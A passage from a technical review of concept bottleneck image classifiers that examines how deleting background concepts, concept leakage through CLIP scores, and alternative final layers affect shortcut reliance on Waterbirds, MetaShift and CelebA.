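Rao and colleagues report the deletion test for only one model, which uses ResNet-50, the smallest of the three versions of CLIP for which they trained autoencoders. The two larger versions gave more accurate classifiers on their main datasets (79.5 and 83.6 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against 72.9 for ResNet-50). A larger version might recognise more kinds of waterbird, which would make keeping the bird concepts more helpful, or it might already rely less on the background, which would leave less room for improvement.

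With only ten concepts, a single one can also have a large effect. "Forest" may account for most of the improvement on waterbirds in front of land, since "clic" is the only other non-bird concept for the landbird class. Deleting the concepts one at a time would have tested this. In a model with hundreds of weights, background information could be spread over many weak concepts, and a person reading the names could more easily miss some.

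The table has no repeated runs. All three versions of the model share the same weights, so variation between runs can't explain the changes in accuracy among them, but it does limit how far the sizes of those changes generalise. Over ten runs on Waterbirds-100, Petryk and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.3 points in the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks, against 2.2 on the standard version of the dataset. Without training images in which the bird and background conflict, small random differences in training can probably determine which of the two a network relies on. The final layer of the CBM should vary less, since fitting a linear layer to fixed concept scores has essentially one best solution. But a newly trained autoencoder would supply different units, and perhaps a different set of ten concepts.

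Rao and colleagues don't compare their edits with deleting randomly chosen concepts either. Keeping only the bird concepts leaves three of the five concepts for landbirds and two of the five for waterbirds. There are 10 ways to make each choice, so 100 selections have the same numbers per class. Testing all of them would take little computing time. If the bird selection gave the smallest or nearly the smallest background gaps, there would be much stronger reason to credit the sorting for the improvement. If many mixed selections did as well, a few influential concepts would be the more likely explanation.

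The sorting depends on the names, and on the judgement of researchers who knew what the shortcut was. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the main findings about this kind of model. They confirmed the core ideas, but not to the extent that Rao and colleagues had presented, and many active units did not seem to match their assigned names. They then changed how units are matched to names, which made the concepts easier to interpret in a user study but slightly reduced accuracy. If "clic" or "landing" is misnamed and actually responds to birds, the edit meant to keep all the bird information deleted some of it, and the opposite edit left some in place. Both errors would make the contrast between the two edits smaller than a correct sorting would show. A unit with a bird name that actually responds to water would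 have the same effect.

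## Results of deleting concepts in other models

The Waterbirds-100 test used one small model whose units are mostly zero. Researchers have also deleted concepts from CBMs that score text concepts with CLIP, and from some whose final layer isn't linear, with less consistent results. Deletion raised accuracy in some models and lowered it in others, and one model no longer recognised any images of one class.

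### Pruning post-hoc CBMs on MetaShift

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call deletion "pruning". When they knew the shortcut and pruned it themselves, average accuracy in ten MetaShift tests rose by about 3 points, or 9 with rescaling. They also ran a user study to check whether people who don't know the shortcut can find it. The study had nine tests, each with one shifted class. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard contained a cat, but no test photograph of a keyboard did.

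The 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete from the ten with the largest positive weights for the class. The researchers compared these choices with random pruning, which deleted the same number of concepts from the same ten, and greedy pruning, which repeatedly deleted the concept whose deletion raised test accuracy most. Greedy pruning needs test labels, so it isn't usable in practice, but it gives a rough upper limit for pruning. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted class, in percent. The hybrid model has a second predictor that bypasses the concepts.

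| Edit | Plain model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Random pruning | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Pruning by volunteers | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning on test-like images | 82.4 | 85.6 |

Random pruning slightly lowered accuracy, while the volunteers' pruning raised it by about 10 points, so the gain came from the choice of concepts and not from having fewer of them. Rao and colleagues' test lacked this control. All 30 volunteers raised the average accuracy over the nine tests, but only 8 raised accuracy in every test.

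The rise in accuracy on the shifted class is puzzling. Deleting a positive weight lowers the class's score on every image where the concept's score is positive, as CLIP's scores for text concepts nearly always are, and leaves the other classes' scores unchanged. Deletion alone could therefore hardly have made a model recognise more keyboards. Presumably the researchers also rescaled the remaining weights, as in their earlier tests, or centred the concept scores first. Rescaling could bias a model towards the shifted class, raising accuracy on that class at the expense of the others. But it should have had the same effect after random pruning, which brought no gain.

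Midavaine and co-authors repeated the MetaShift tests in a 2024 reproducibility study. Bénard and colleagues cite it mainly for its figure of about 50 non-zero weights per class on CIFAR-10. If the MetaShift models were similarly dense, the volunteers saw only a small part of the concepts with non-zero weights for each class, and the concepts they deleted may have had close substitutes among the rest.

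### The Hoeffding CBM

Bénard and colleagues designed a model, the Hoeffding CBM, that needs fewer concepts. Its final layer adds up the curves described earlier, which they derive from gradient-boosted trees fitted to all the concept scores. A mathematical result called the Hoeffding decomposition makes this sum unique under certain conditions. They keep the curve for concept $j$ only if it accounts for a large enough share of the variation in the class score $f$:

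$$\mathbb{V}[f_j(z_j)] > \alpha\,\mathbb{V}[f(z)]$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance over images, and they choose the threshold $\alpha$ to obtain the desired NEC. They then refit the trees with the selected concepts, constraining each curve to only rise or only fall, whichever it mostly did in the first fit.

They argue that a linear final layer tends to select irrelevant concepts because the true relation between a concept and a class is rarely a straight line. Their example has two concepts with scores $u$ and $v$. The true class score is zero when $u$ is below 0.5 and $10(u - 0.5)$ when it is above. The second concept has the score $v = 1 - 2u$ when $u$ is below 0.5 and zero otherwise, so it adds no information. But apart from some added noise, the true class score is exactly

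$$10u + 5v - 5$$

A linear model explained 80 percent of the variance in the class score with $u$ alone and 94 percent with both $u$ and $v$. The curve method explained 99 percent and gave $v$ an almost flat curve.

The example also suggests why deletion can damage a linear model. An image with $u = 0.1$ has $v = 0.8$ and a class score of zero. If someone deletes $v$ as irrelevant, the score drops to −4. $v$ corrected the straight line fitted to $u$, and without that correction the line is wrong for half of the images.

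To test concept selection on real data, Bénard and colleagues gave each concept a degraded copy, made by capping its highest scores and adding noise. On Waterbirds with an NEC of 10, degraded copies made up 86 percent of the concepts the linear model selected, compared with 6 percent for the Hoeffding CBM. With an NEC of 5, the shares were 78 percent and zero.

But this selection doesn't protect against shortcuts. Bénard and colleagues define the relevant concepts as the smallest set that predicts the label as well as the full list. If the background helps predict the label in the training data, "lake" can be relevant by this definition, and their Waterbirds model selected it. They also acknowledge that a concept score can contain information that no concept on the list describes. On satellite images, their model used "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for forest, which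 they attribute to the blue-green colour of forests.

### Deletion on CIFAR-10 and MetaShift

On CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues took a linear model and a Hoeffding CBM, each with an NEC of 10, and deleted every concept that was clearly irrelevant to the class it supported. The linear model had 13 such concepts, including "horse's foot" and "ratline" (a rope step in a ship's rigging) as evidence for frogs, and the Hoeffding CBM had five. Deleting them lowered the linear model's accuracy from 96.4 to 85.1 percent and the Hoeffding CBM's from 96.2 to 95.1 percent. The linear model lost more partly because more of its concepts were deleted, but it also lost about four times as much accuracy per deleted concept. This fits the idea that some of the irrelevant concepts were correcting the fit of relevant ones.

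One of the five classes in the MetaShift test, beds or tables, appears alongside different things in training and testing. Bénard and colleagues deleted the spurious concepts selected for that class, without refitting. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, again with an NEC of 10.

| Training images | Test images | Linear, before | Linear, after | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
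| Bed with cat | Bed with dog | 90.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Bed with dog | Bed with cat | 91.8 | 77.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Table with books | Table with cat | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Table with books | Table with dog | 80.0 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Table with cat | Table with dog | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| Table with dog | Table with cat | 83.2 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | | 85.0 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 |

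Deleting the shortcut never helped the linear model, and it helped the Hoeffding CBM only once, by 0.4 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found an average gain from doing the same. One likely reason for the difference is that the shortcut had done these models little harm. After training on beds with cats, the linear model already recognised 78 percent of beds with dogs. The kind of shift may also matter. CLIP's "cat" score is probably higher for a dog than for an aeroplane, so "cat" can remain useful evidence for a bed when one pet replaces another. It would be less useful if the test images had no animal, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests with tables and keyboards.

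The two bed tests account for about 70 percent of the linear model's total loss. On the four table tests, the linear model lost an average of 3.2 points and the Hoeffding CBM lost an average of 2.0, though the two models lost almost the same amount on the last table test.

When the researchers deleted "cat" in the first test, the linear model's accuracy on beds dropped from 78 percent to zero. They take this as a sign that the model had relied fully on the shortcut. But the test images of beds were not supposed to contain cats, and the model had recognised most of them anyway. If it had needed to detect an actual cat, it should have failed before the deletion. The "cat" concept must have been adding to the bed score on images of dogs, and possibly on all images. Deleting it lowered the bed score so far that another class always won. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 92 to 98 percent, as one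 would expect if the model had become less likely to answer "bed". The drop to zero shows that the bed score needed the contribution from "cat", but a constant shift in that score may explain much of the drop.

### What surviving accuracy can mean

After the same deletion, the Hoeffding CBM recognised 82 percent of the beds, down from 87 percent. It plausibly relied less on "cat" to recognise beds than the other model did. Bénard and colleagues conclude more broadly that it "learns more faithful and independent concept representations", but that can't be quite right, since both models use the same CLIP scores and differ only in how they select and combine them.

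Even so, high accuracy after a deletion has at least two explanations. The model may recognise the bed itself through concepts such as "pillow", or it may use other concepts that respond to pets, which would work just as well on a bed with a dog. Deleting all the animal concepts, or testing on beds without animals, would help distinguish these explanations.

Redundant concepts should make a model more robust to deletion. If a classifier had five units that all responded to cats, deleting one would change little, though the classifier would still depend on cats. The test with degraded copies suggests that linear models select more redundant concepts than Hoeffding CBMs do, yet only the linear model collapsed after deletion. Redundancy of this simple kind doesn't explain the difference between the two models, but it does make stable accuracy alone poor evidence that a model doesn't depend on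 a shortcut.

The shape of the curves is another possible explanation. Many of them are flat and close to zero at low concept scores. If a dog's "cat" score falls on the flat part, "cat" adds almost nothing to the bed score, so deleting it barely changes that score. A linear weight has no flat part, so a middling "cat" score contributes moderately to the bed score, and deleting "cat" removes that contribution.

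For each image, Bénard and colleagues also looked for a minimal set of concepts whose scores guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other scores take within their training range. On Waterbirds with an NEC of 10, this set contained 5.0 concepts per class on average for the Hoeffding CBM and 9.2 for the linear model, so nearly every concept in the linear model could help to change a prediction. On CIFAR-10, the averages were almost equal, at 3.9 and 3.8, although the linear model lost far more accuracy there when the researchers deleted its irrelevant concepts. The measure is based on the worst possible combination of scores, which deleting concepts may not produce.

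### Bird and background concepts on Waterbirds

Bénard and colleagues then repeated Rao and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds. They used Enouen and Galhotra's list of 533 text concepts and sorted the concepts each model selected into bird and background concepts. In the Hoeffding CBM, they counted four as bird concepts: "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body". They counted "harbor", "lake", "sea", "tree" and "lacelike" as background, along with "matted" for landbirds and "porous" for waterbirds. "Lacelike", "matted" and "porous" are textures that could also describe plumage.

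Each selection of concepts was tested with and without refitting the final layer. The average in the table is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, and all values are percentages.

| Concepts kept | Refitted | Average | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: all | | 67.8 | 61.2 | 22.1 | 99.7 | 88.3 |
| Linear: bird | no | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
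| Linear: bird | yes | 71.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 99.6 | 77.3 |
| Linear: background | no | 62.9 | 61.6 | 7.3 | 99.7 | 83.0 |
| Linear: background | yes | 62.8 | 50.1 | 14.6 | 99.6 | 86.9 |
| Hoeffding: all | | 70.4 | 58.0 | 34.9 | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| Hoeffding: bird | no | 61.4 | 97.7 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 36.1 |
| Hoeffding: bird | yes | 72.7 | 68.1 | 41.3 | 98.9 | 82.7 |
| Hoeffding: background | no | 64.1 | 45.5 | 22.1 | 99.1 | 89.9 |
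| Hoeffding: background | yes | 65.0 | 47.6 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 90.0 |

When the researchers kept only the bird concepts in the Hoeffding CBM and didn't refit it, accuracy on landbirds on water rose by almost 40 points, but worst-group accuracy dropped from 34.9 to 11.7 percent. Accuracy rose in both landbird groups and fell in both waterbird groups, which is the pattern a threshold shift would produce.

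By contrast, the background gap improved, falling from 41.6 to 2.3 points for landbirds and from 54.4 to 24.4 for waterbirds. The background affected the answers less, but largely because the model now answered "landbird" almost regardless of the image.

A rough calculation suggests that the model could still tell the birds apart after the deletion. Before the deletion, it answered "waterbird" for 89.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 42.0 percent of landbirds on water. Afterwards, the figures were 36.1 and 2.3 percent. If the class scores of both kinds of bird follow normal distributions with equal spread, their means were about 1.4 standard deviations apart before and 1.6 after. The scores are sums of step-like curves and may not be close to normal, so the small increase means little. But the calculation shows no sign that the model separated the birds less well on water, and a lower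 threshold for answering "waterbird" would have corrected many of the new errors on waterbirds.

Refitting on the bird concepts raised accuracy on both mismatched groups in both models. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.1 points in the linear model and by 6.4 in the Hoeffding CBM, though accuracy on waterbirds on water fell. The better refitted model still misclassified 59 percent of waterbirds on land, and its background gap for waterbirds was 41 points, so Bénard and colleagues overstate the result when they say it confirms that the bird concepts are "sufficient for robust classification under distribution shift". Rao and colleagues' model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3 percent with bird concepts alone and no refitting, but it used different concepts, and the two tests may have used different versions of the dataset.

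Keeping only the background concepts lowered worst-group accuracy in every case, as Rao and colleagues also found. The drops were smaller, at 7.5 to 14.8 points compared with 29 in their model, because these models already did badly on waterbirds on land and had less accuracy to lose. The background concepts also carry some information about the bird. With only these concepts and no refitting, the Hoeffding CBM predicted "waterbird" for 89.9 percent of waterbirds on water but only 54.5 percent of landbirds on water. These figures would be similar if the predictions depended only on the scene. Either the texture concepts describe the birds, or scores such as "sea" partly reflect which bird is in the picture.

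### An implausible result and two descriptions of the dataset

With bird concepts alone and no refitting, the linear model's reported accuracy was zero on both mismatched groups and 100 percent on both matched ones. This result is hard to believe, because a model would get these scores if it read the background perfectly and always followed it. Bénard and colleagues call the edited model a trivial predictor and explain that it had no useful signal left. But a model without any signal would give every image the same answer. If that answer were "landbird", it would get both landbird groups entirely right and both waterbird groups entirely wrong.

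A model would be very unlikely to gain this ability by losing its background concepts. Even when it had only those concepts, the linear model got 17 percent of waterbirds on water wrong. A reporting error seems more likely. For a model that always answers "landbird", swapping the accuracies for landbirds on water and waterbirds on water would produce exactly the reported values. The average accuracy is 50 percent either way, so it can't show whether they were swapped. Until someone repeats the test, this result is not good evidence about what the linear model relied on.

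The researchers also don't make clear which version of Waterbirds they used. They write in one place that training birds are "predominantly" on their usual backgrounds, which describes the standard version, but elsewhere that the mismatched groups are absent from training, which describes Waterbirds-100. Both versions have 4,795 training images, so the image count can't distinguish them. The low starting accuracies might suggest Waterbirds-100, but a limit of ten concepts per class could also explain them.

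The difference matters most for the refitted models, because only the standard version has training images from which they can learn to rely on the bird rather than the background.

### CHOQOLATE on Waterbirds and CelebA

Kazmierczak and colleagues deleted the misleading concepts from CHOQOLATE, their model with pairwise terms, but didn't try deleting the intended ones. For Waterbirds, they deleted nine of 57 concepts: "green", "sea", "river", "lake", "grass", "rocks", "trees", "sky" and "blue". Overall accuracy rose from 84.6 to 89.5 percent, and worst-group accuracy rose by about 22 points, as mentioned earlier.

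This improvement contrasts with Bénard and colleagues' results without refitting, although both teams score text concepts with CLIP. CHOQOLATE rescales the remaining weights, which helps keep the class scores near their usual level. Rao and colleagues' sparse units have a similar advantage because zero is a normal value for them. So the edits that raised worst-group accuracy without refitting were the ones that should disturb the balance between classes least. The models differ in many other ways, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

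Because the uncertainty is large, Kazmierczak and colleagues treat deleting the concepts after training as comparable to leaving them out from the start. They suggest that deletion might still have an advantage because it adds a negative signal that suppresses the unwanted patterns. This is hard to follow, since a concept with zero weight can't suppress anything. It seems more plausible that the background concepts absorbed much of the background signal during training, so less of it ended up in the bird concepts. A model that never had the background concepts would have to get that signal from the bird concepts.

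On CelebA, 12 of the 47 concepts were deleted, including "masculine face", "lipstick", "wearing earrings" and "beard". The table shows worst-group accuracies in percent with the reported uncertainties.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original CHOQOLATE | 46.5 ± 2.9 | 23.9 ± 2.7 |
| Trained without the misleading concepts | 60.3 ± 3.5 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Misleading concepts deleted after training | 68.3 ± 10.1 | 37.8 ± 12.0 |
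| Projection | 58.8 ± 3.7 | 32.0 ± 3.3 |
| Calibrated projection | 64.1 ± 2.1 | 11.4 ± 4.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 53.2 ± 8.8 | 37.9 ± 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 ± 9.5 | 47.2 ± 3.2 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that deletion performs about as well as methods that need group labels or retraining. The results in this table support that for Waterbirds, but group DRO does better on CelebA. Deletion also matches these methods only in a setting where they perform poorly. They do far worse here than in the published results that Garg and colleagues collected, where group DRO reached 90.7 percent on Waterbirds and deep feature reweighting reached 92.1 percent. This may be because Kazmierczak and colleagues applied them to a much smaller model.

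Deletion also left worst-group accuracy on CelebA below 40 percent. The concepts that remained include "long hair", "short hair", "bald head", "receding hairline" and "bushy eyebrows". They describe the hair or the face, so keeping them is reasonable, but most are also evidence of whether the person is a man or a woman.

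## Background information that remains in the kept concepts

Removal can fail when the kept concepts partly encode what the user deleted. After a user removes "lake", water can still influence the class if it raises the score for "duck-like body", a concept that a careful user would keep.

Even a modest background effect on a kept concept can lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose that "duck-like body" is the only concept left and that waterbirds score 0.06 higher on average than landbirds on the same background. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, accuracy is 93 percent in every group. Now suppose that water also adds 0.04 to the score, and the threshold moves to the new midpoint. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are now 0.10 apart on average, and accuracy on both rises to 99 percent.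 Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are only 0.02 apart, and accuracy on both falls to 69 percent, which leaves a 30-point gap even though no background concept remains.

### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage is information in a concept score that the concept's name doesn't cover. Bénard and colleagues cite Havasi et al. (2022) for the problem and take the names of its two kinds from Parisini et al. (2025). Concept-task leakage is information that no concept on the list describes, and interconcept leakage is information about another concept on the list.

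Deleting concepts can change one kind of leakage into the other. While "lake" is on the list, water information in the "duck-like body" score is interconcept leakage. Once a user deletes "lake" and the other water concepts, nothing left on the list describes water, so the same information counts as concept-task leakage even though the score hasn't changed.

A correlation between a bird concept and water is not enough to show leakage. Even a perfect "webbed feet" score would be higher on water in the training images, because most of the birds there have webbed feet. The question is whether the score changes with the background when the bird stays the same. The test suggested earlier for "porous", which puts the same bird on different backgrounds, can answer this. If $\delta_j$ is the average score of concept $j$ on water minus its average on land, and the final layer is linear, the background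 still changes the class score by

$$\Delta = \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} w_j\,\delta_j$$

This measure would show how much background information gets through a given set of kept concepts, and which concepts carry it.

### How trained extractors learn the background

A concept extractor trained on labelled images can learn anything in the picture that predicts the labels. The majority-vote labels that Koh and colleagues used for birds make this easier because they apply even to photographs where the labelled part is hidden. The extractor can then reduce its error by recognising the species from any available clue, including where it was photographed. Koh and colleagues note that a model with spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed.

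Class labels can add more hidden information, depending on how the two steps are trained. Koh and colleagues compared three ways. An independent model fits the extractor to the concept labels and the final layer to the true concepts. A sequential model fits the final layer to the extractor's scores instead. A joint model trains both steps at once and minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

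where $L_Y$ is the loss on the class, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the scores must follow their labels. With a small $\lambda$, the extractor can trade concept accuracy for class accuracy.

When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 on knee X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error in the severity grade. If the scores had still measured the named concepts, the true values should have reduced the error. This is an early example of the problem, although they described it as poor alignment with the true concepts.

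Restricting the scores leaves less room for extra information. When Koh and colleagues squeezed the bird scores into the range from 0 to 1 before the final layer, per-image corrections worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. They suspected that the squeezing made training harder, though a loss of hidden information could also have contributed. A "hard" CBM (Havasi and co-authors, cited by Bénard and colleagues) turns each score into a yes or no. This blocks background effects too small to push a score across the cutoff. It would change nothing in the "duck-like body" example, where the classifier already uses a single cutoff and water pushes many scores across it.

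### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested whether a CBM with hand-labelled bird attributes is less affected by backgrounds than an ordinary network. To make their dataset, TravelingBirds, they cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto scenes from Places, giving each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen category of scene. They shuffled the assignment for the test images. For example, all robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. The table shows the error rates on TravelingBirds and on the original photographs, in percent.

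| Model | Species error, original | Species error, shuffled | Concept error, original | Concept error, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 62.7 | | |
| Joint CBM | 19.9 | 48.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3 | 49.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The ordinary network was the most accurate of the four on the original photographs and the least accurate on the shuffled ones, by at least 13 points. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each attribute, so the attribute appears on many backgrounds in training and is less correlated with any one of them. If 20 of the 200 species have black wings and all species are equally common, the correlation between "black wings" and the background of one of those species is

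$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 20/200}{20\,(1 - 1/200)}} \approx 0.21$$

The correlation between a species and its own background is 1.

The protection is only partial. In the training images, the background identifies the species and so still determines every attribute. To use this for "black wings", an extractor would have to learn 20 kinds of scene instead of one, which is harder but possible. Concept errors were also about twice as frequent as on the original photographs, with about eight wrong attributes per image instead of three or four. Some of the extra errors may come from the pasting. But the final layer of the independent model was trained only on true attributes, so the background could affect its predictions only through wrong attribute scores, and it still misclassified nearly half of the birds.

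With two classes, this protection largely disappears. The class determines the background in Waterbirds-100, so an attribute's correlation with water is the same as its correlation with the class. "Black wings" may be about equally common in both classes, in which case the background would barely help its extractor predict it. But such an attribute is also of little use for classification. The most useful attribute possible is one that all waterbirds and no landbirds have, and its correlation with water is 1. In the standard version of Waterbirds, that correlation is still 0.87, based on the training counts.

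Koh and colleagues write that the robustness of CBMs depends on the concepts and on the kind of shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

### Leakage in frozen CLIP scores

When a frozen CLIP model scores the concepts, it isn't trained on the Waterbirds images, so any leakage comes from its original training. CLIP represents the whole image, bird and background together, as a single vector. If that vector is roughly the sum of a bird part and a background part, its similarity to "duck-like body" is also a sum of two parts, and the background part is zero only if the background's direction is orthogonal to the phrase's. There is little reason to expect this, because captions that mention ducks usually accompany pictures with water.

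The final layer can make the problem worse by selecting leaky concepts, even when the concept scores are frozen. For example, two versions of "duck-like body" could have the values from the opening example, one unaffected by water and one that water raises by 0.04. The unaffected version gets 93 percent of the Waterbirds-100 training images right, and the affected version gets 99 percent. Training would therefore favour the affected version, even though it gets only 69 percent of the mismatched test images right.

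A linear model for satellite images by Bénard and colleagues used "streetlights and road signs" and "regularly maintained and paved surfaces" as evidence for the class "Sea & Lake". Anyone reading these names would see that the concepts are wrong for the class and remove them. It is harder to notice when a bird concept responds to water, because its name fits the class.

### Random concepts and long lists

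With enough concepts, the names need not mean anything for the classifier to work. Let $a$ be CLIP's image vector, with $d$ numbers, and let the rows of a matrix $C$ be the concept vectors. The concept scores are $Ca$, and a linear final layer with weights $w$ computes

$$w^{\top} C a = (C^{\top} w)^{\top} a$$

If $C$ has at least $d$ linearly independent rows, then for any vector $v$ there is a $w$ with $C^{\top}w = v$. The CBM can therefore reproduce every linear classifier on the image vector, including one that relies on the background. Random vectors would work as well as the vectors for "webbed feet" and "lake", since $d$ random vectors are almost always linearly independent. High accuracy alone is not evidence that a CBM uses its concepts according to their names.

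The version of CLIP that Bénard and colleagues used represents each concept as a vector with $d = 768$ dimensions. Their concept lists for ImageNet (4,751 concepts) and for a set of 45 satellite classes (2,250) are much larger than this. If the concepts left after deleting "lake" still span the whole space, the "lake" vector is a weighted sum of their vectors, so a refitted final layer could compute the exact lake score from the remaining scores. The Waterbirds list has 533 concepts, too few to span the space, so exact recovery isn't guaranteed. But even the span of 532 random vectors would capture on average 69 percent of the squared length of the "lake" vector, and a list with related concepts such as "sea" and "harbor" should capture more.

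The main reason to limit the number of effective concepts (NEC) is that large numbers of concepts favour leakage. Bénard and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Srivastava and co-authors for this point, and the same paper is the source of the recommended NEC of about five. Ten random directions capture only 1.3 percent of the squared length of an arbitrary vector in 768 dimensions. A trained model captures more because it selects its ten from a long list, but it has far less freedom than with hundreds.

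The limit can substantially reduce accuracy when there are many classes. On the 200 bird species, Bénard and colleagues' linear model reached 64.5 percent accuracy with an NEC of 10 and 44.1 percent with an NEC of 5. The limit also can't remove leakage within a single score, so a model with only one concept can still have a 30-point background gap, as in the opening example.

### Tests with injected leakage

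Natural leakage is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct CLIP score for a concept like "duck-like body". Bénard and colleagues avoided this problem by using the degraded copies described earlier. They repeated that test with different amounts of noise, with SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP), and with copies made by squaring the score instead of capping it. The table gives the percentage of selected concepts on Waterbirds that were copies.

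| Type of copy | Linear, NEC 5 | Linear, NEC 10 | Hoeffding, NEC 5 | Hoeffding, NEC 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, noise variance 0.5 | 86 | 88 | 6 | 13 |
| Capped, noise variance 1 | 78 | 86 | 0 | 6 |
| Capped, noise variance 2 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 2 |
| Capped, noise variance 1, SigLIP | 100 | 87 | 0 | 18 |
| Squared, noise variance 1 | 12 | 17 | 4 | 14 |

Half of the candidates were copies, so random selection would give 50 percent. With moderate noise, the linear model selected capped copies more often than the originals, but it selected few squared ones. This may be because a concept's effect usually levels off at high scores. A capped score also levels off, so it works well with a linear weight, while a squared score curves the other way. If so, the test partly measures how well each copy fits a linear relationship.

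With squared copies and an NEC of 10, the Hoeffding CBM had almost no advantage. More importantly for Waterbirds, its resistance to copies doesn't remove water information from the original "duck-like body" score. A good selection method can leave out a copy because it adds nothing to the original. But the leaked water information helps predict the training labels, and no clean version of the concept is available to replace it.

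### Gaps that survive refitting

Their Waterbirds results suggest that this leakage is substantial. The table shows background gaps in percentage points, calculated from the group accuracies in the previous section. "Refitted" means they retrained the final layer on only the concepts named.

| Final layer | Concepts | Gap, landbirds | Gap, waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All selected | 38.5 | 66.2 |
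| Linear | Bird only, refitted | 25.1 | 42.1 |
| Linear | Background only, refitted | 49.5 | 72.3 |
| Hoeffding | All selected | 41.6 | 54.4 |
| Hoeffding | Bird only, refitted | 30.8 | 41.4 |
| Hoeffding | Background only, refitted | 51.5 | 66.8 |

Bénard and colleagues deleted every concept they regarded as background, but about two-thirds of the gap remained in the linear model and three-quarters in the Hoeffding CBM. Rao and colleagues' ten-concept model had gaps less than half as large when it kept only its bird concepts. Its discovered units may leak less background information, but the models also differ in their final layers and training procedures.

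Leakage isn't the only possible explanation. A duck in a forest may simply be harder to recognise, because CLIP has seen few of them. Unfortunately, group accuracies can't separate the two explanations. Let $y$ be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let $b$ be 1 on water and −1 on land. Suppose that the evidence from the bird has strength $s$, plus $t$ on its usual background and minus $t$ on the other. Since $y^2 = 1$, the class score is

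$$y\,(s + t\,y\,b) = s\,y + t\,b$$

A model that recognises birds equally well everywhere and adds $t$ for water would have the same score, so the two models would have the same accuracy in each of the four groups.

If a foreign background makes the bird unrecognisable, the model should tend towards "landbird", the class of 77 percent of the training images. That could explain the errors on waterbirds on land, but it doesn't easily explain why the refitted Hoeffding CBM labels 32 percent of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 1 percent of landbirds on land. Something about the water seems to count as evidence for a waterbird, or the lack of trees as evidence against a landbird. The kept concept "tree-clinging-like body" could well produce the second effect.

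The pixel test in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, on a different model, also suggests that background information contributes to the errors. Filling the scenery with a flat colour makes the background equally unnatural for every bird. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, this shouldn't help the mismatched groups, yet accuracy on both rose by more than seven points. A more decisive test would paste the birds into scenes that are neither land habitat nor water, such as coffee shops. If unfamiliar scenes make birds hard to recognise, accuracy should drop for both classes, as it does on the wrong habitat. If water and forest affect the bird scores, accuracy for each class should lie between its values on the two habitats.

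### Tying concepts to parts of the image

If scenery affects the scores for bird concepts because CLIP scores the whole picture, one remedy is to score each concept on only part of it. Bénard and colleagues did a simple version of this for vehicles, aircraft and ships in satellite images. They scored concepts about the object on a tight crop and concepts about the surroundings on a crop ten times as wide and high. Most of the sea around a ship is then outside the crop that CLIP uses to score the ship's shape. They didn't design this to protect against shortcuts, and the tight crop still includes whatever is in the corners of the box.

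*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* introduces a more elaborate model, SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP first picks the listed concepts that best fit the image. A detector draws boxes around whatever matches each phrase, and a segmentation model outlines the object in each box. The classifier processes each cut-out region separately and computes a list of concept scores $z_i$ for region $i$. The score for class $y$ is then

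$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,(w_y^{\top} z_i + b_y)$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ are learned and sum to one over the regions. (Some versions also adjust for the size of the region.) Water outside a bird's outline can't change that region's concept scores, though a separate water region can still contribute to the class.

The table shows the Waterbirds results in percent.

| Model | Average | Worst group |
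|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 81.8 | 54.6 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6 | 57.9 |
| SALF-CBM | 78.9 | 65.1 |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7 | 72.0 |

SALF-CBM also computes local concept scores, by drawing a red circle at each of 49 positions and scoring each resulting image with CLIP. The researchers had to rebuild the model because its full training code wasn't available, so its result is less certain. Both models with local concepts beat both models without them, but remain far below group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which the same comparison lists at 86.0 and 92.9 percent.

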